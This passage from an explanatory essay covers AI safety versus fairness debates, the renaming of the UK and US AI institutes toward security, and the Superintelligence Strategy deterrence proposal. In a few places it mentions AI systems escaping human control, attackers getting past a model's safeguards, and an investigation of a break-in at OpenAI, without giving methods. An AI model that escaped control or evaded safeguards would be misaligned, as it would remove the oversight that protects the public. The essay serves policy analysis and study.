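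Only the 0.42-point fall in May suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it, so it may well have been chance. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment can't rule out an effect confined to Britain.

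Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, used the study in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* to argue that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news item that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her reading is better because participants saw five headlines in one sitting, and years of news coverage might affect people differently.

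Public concern also differs from an agency's resources because people can worry about one risk without worrying less about another. A participant could rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but an agency with a hundred testers can't assign all of them to both at once, and its computing time and meetings with ministers are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

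Britain's institute offers some evidence for each side. Ministers funded it partly out of fear of catastrophe. That fear may have made its two early studies of bias possible and later led it to stop doing them, though the staff didn't give that as their reason for stopping.

Campaigners who worry about extreme risks have a practical reason to talk about ordinary harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI rules. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when a message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners would lose support by talking only about catastrophe.

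### Does safety already include fairness?

Some researchers say that fairness was part of AI safety all along. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, bias, privacy and economic harm are safety problems, as are terrorism and loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer it to two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to work that uses safety engineering methods.

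Some AI safety researchers argue that narrow definitions of AI safety separate problems with a common cause. A language model, for example, can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. They also argue that a field that judges every project by how much harm it would prevent should do more good than one that rules some projects out in advance.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also answer the argument from severity. Under their definition, research on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but could still come first if it would prevent the most harm, though they suspect it often wouldn't. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also warn that a definition limited to future catastrophes makes "safety-washing" easier, because it lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

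For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what safety researchers publish. They searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023, added influential papers and work connected with them, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383. Some of these papers discussed extinction directly, but the largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", meaning mislabelled or unusual data that can cause a model to make errors. Others dealt with deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, or machines that do something dangerous while learning by trial and error.

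Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety naturally extends the safety work engineers do on aircraft and medicines. They worry that presenting it as an effort to prevent human extinction puts off researchers who doubt AI poses that risk, and makes them resist safety measures in general.

However, that breadth is mostly in engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks into eight types, and discrimination is not one of them. A hiring model can handle messy data well and still reject more women than men. Their search terms also favoured engineering because they included any word beginning with "robust", although the reviewers removed papers that gave no safety reason for the work. The review also excluded online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place.

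In their 2026 study of both fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found more useful common ground. Ethics and safety researchers both work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend starting with these shared problems and leaving philosophical differences for later. Researchers from the two fields could, for example, design tests together. One set of trial claims could show both whether the welfare office's chatbot hides its errors and whether it refuses disabled people more often.

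In 2024, before either institute changed its name, Qi and colleagues argued for bringing safety and security together. They listed biased output as a safety problem, alongside self-driving cars that hit pedestrians. They also explained that a security failure can lead to a safety failure, as when an attacker gets past a model's safeguards and the model then harms the outside world. Nuclear treaties have traditionally dealt with accidents and sabotage separately, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had recently suggested that the two groups of specialists should cooperate more. On fairness, though, Qi and colleagues mostly referred readers to other researchers.

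The critics have good reason to doubt that a better definition would be enough. The British government's 2023 definition of AI safety was about as broad as the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini want, yet the institute's work on bias lapsed within months. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also concede part of Brian Chen's objection to broad definitions by leaving many questions about power, legitimacy and justice outside the field, on the grounds that these aren't about reducing harm. One such question is who gave a chatbot the authority to judge a claimant.

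The two sides also disagree about engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think limiting AI safety to them would exclude valuable work, while Khlaaf and Myers West think the problems began when AI companies abandoned them. Both can be right, because researchers need room to explore ideas that don't yet have a method, and an army needs to know how often a targeting model makes mistakes before relying on it.

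### Did security language keep the institutes alive?

In early 2025 the American institute's future was in doubt. Donald Trump had revoked the Biden order that created it, though he had left the institute in place. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had targeted its parent agency, NIST, where dozens of people lost their jobs, and nobody from the institute joined the American delegation to the Paris summit.

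NIST removed the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside partners. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came more or less straight from the White House. She was not surprised "that rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist", according to EMEA Tribune's reprint of the story, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

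Biderman was explaining the decision more than defending it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more positive about the name changes. When Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, he said that "the work needs to go on" whatever the institute was called, as MacKenzie reported in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He argued that a country can't be secure if its AI is unsafe. When the American institute became CAISI, he credited bipartisan support and, according to MacKenzie, said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

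Leicht describes the political calculation behind this approach. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, from March 2025, he suggested that safety advocates might be looking for a message that would appeal to the new administration, since Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial product but might be willing to make a strategic technology safer and more reliable. In *No More Neutral Experts*, he recalls that advocates in 2023 could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. Since then, AI safety has come to be seen as Biden-era regulation.

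The American institute did survive, but the timing doesn't fit the explanation very well. Its first known concession, the rewrite Biderman described, was to the campaign against "woke AI", and the security remit came later. The argument hardly applies to Britain, where Kyle's government showed no sign of wanting to close its institute.

CAISI, a civilian institute, did regain some standing. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes its "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed" and credits the quality of its staff. But Trump still gave the NSA the main say over which models need a review.

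A researcher who worked for another organisation that cooperated with the institute drew the opposite lesson from the events of early 2025. The researcher, who asked WIRED for anonymity for fear of reprisal, alleged that many colleagues had "cozied up" to Republicans to keep a seat at the table, and hoped they would realise that their new friends were "face-eating leopards who only care about power". The phrase comes from an internet joke about a woman who votes for the Leopards Eating People's Faces Party and is shocked when a leopard eats her face.

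The researcher named nobody, so the accusation is hard to check. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a year later fits the accusation rather well, since the company's defence work didn't protect it. But the dispute doesn't prove that keeping its distance would have worked better. An institute inside the government has even less freedom than a company to refuse what ministers want, and researchers who stay out of policy discussions can't raise objections during them.

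### The safety advocates who disagree

Not every safety advocate defended the new names. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day Kyle announced the British change. It warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", and compared worrying only about misuse to checking who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. AI systems might soon help to run water supplies, electricity grids and financial markets, where a malfunction could be devastating even if nobody intended harm.

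The group shared the critics' objection to the narrowing but not their main reason for it. It said the merit of work on bias "can be debated", and it thought some people had stretched the meaning of "AI safety" to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. It also overstated how much the British remit had shrunk, since Kyle had kept loss of control in it.

Even so, its argument is more useful to the critics than it may look, because a welfare chatbot that misreads a payslip has malfunctioned, whatever anyone thinks about bias. Khlaaf made a similar point about defence in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), warning that the weaknesses of frontier models "cannot be easily fixed or patched". Safety advocates and critics of the security turn could probably work together most easily on reliability.

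Other safety advocates embraced national security. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that "a national security lens" is the most effective way to deal with AI's challenges. Dan Hendrycks is a leading advocate of AI safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which had recently won a major defence contract, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. They name three threats, which are rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control, and propose three responses:

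- Deterrence: if one country tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals threaten to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, in the last resort, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
- Nonproliferation: governments keep track of advanced chips, developers guard their models against theft, and safeguards stop users from getting help with weapons.
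- Competitiveness: countries make their own chips, adopt AI in their armed forces and economies, and set legal limits on what AI agents may do.

The deterrence plan depends on countries fearing a rival's attempt to build a superintelligent system. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and impose its will on everyone else. Either possibility gives other countries a reason to stop the project early.

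Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the Center for AI Policy's main objection because they count loss of control as a security threat. They also discuss automation and inaccurate information as matters of political stability. Their approach therefore includes some social questions, but mainly where these affect the strength of the state. Discrimination that doesn't threaten political stability would still have trouble getting onto the agenda.

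Their plan also drew criticism from people who take catastrophic risks seriously. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threat of sabotage could lead to war. If developers protected their data centres well enough against hackers and saboteurs, a rival could enforce the threat only with missiles, and firing them would risk nuclear escalation. Better protection for AI projects, which Hendrycks and colleagues want for other reasons, could therefore make deterrence more dangerous.

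Leicht objected that people were treating a government takeover of AI as inevitable, and might bring it about by planning for it. In March 2025 he joked, "Quick, rename the safety institute!" He expected secrecy to weaken democratic oversight, because officials could tell outside experts that they hadn't seen the real evidence. He also thought the change would be hard to reverse, and that military competition would encourage developers to cut corners on safety. The civil-liberties groups raise similar objections, but Leicht worries more about damage to the American AI industry.

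By the summer of 2026, he had changed his mind about resisting securitisation. In *Locked Down*, written just after the White House refused to publish its framework for reviewing models, he predicted that "securitisation will proceed" because the risks are real and the state is powerful. He called the case for it "too good on the substance" to oppose head-on. He now wanted to spread power more widely by keeping civilian agencies involved, protecting whistleblowers, passing at least a minimal law and building up independent evaluators. He noted that people concerned about safety were glad that METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's break-in, and that many would have felt much worse if an intelligence agency had done it.

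Civil-liberties groups and AI ethics researchers could support most of that list, and it would make secret decisions easier to challenge. But it wouldn't necessarily bring back research on fairness. Independent evaluators run the tests that the law requires or their clients request. If Congress wrote a law only about catastrophic risks, evaluators would have no more reason to look for discrimination than CAISI has now.
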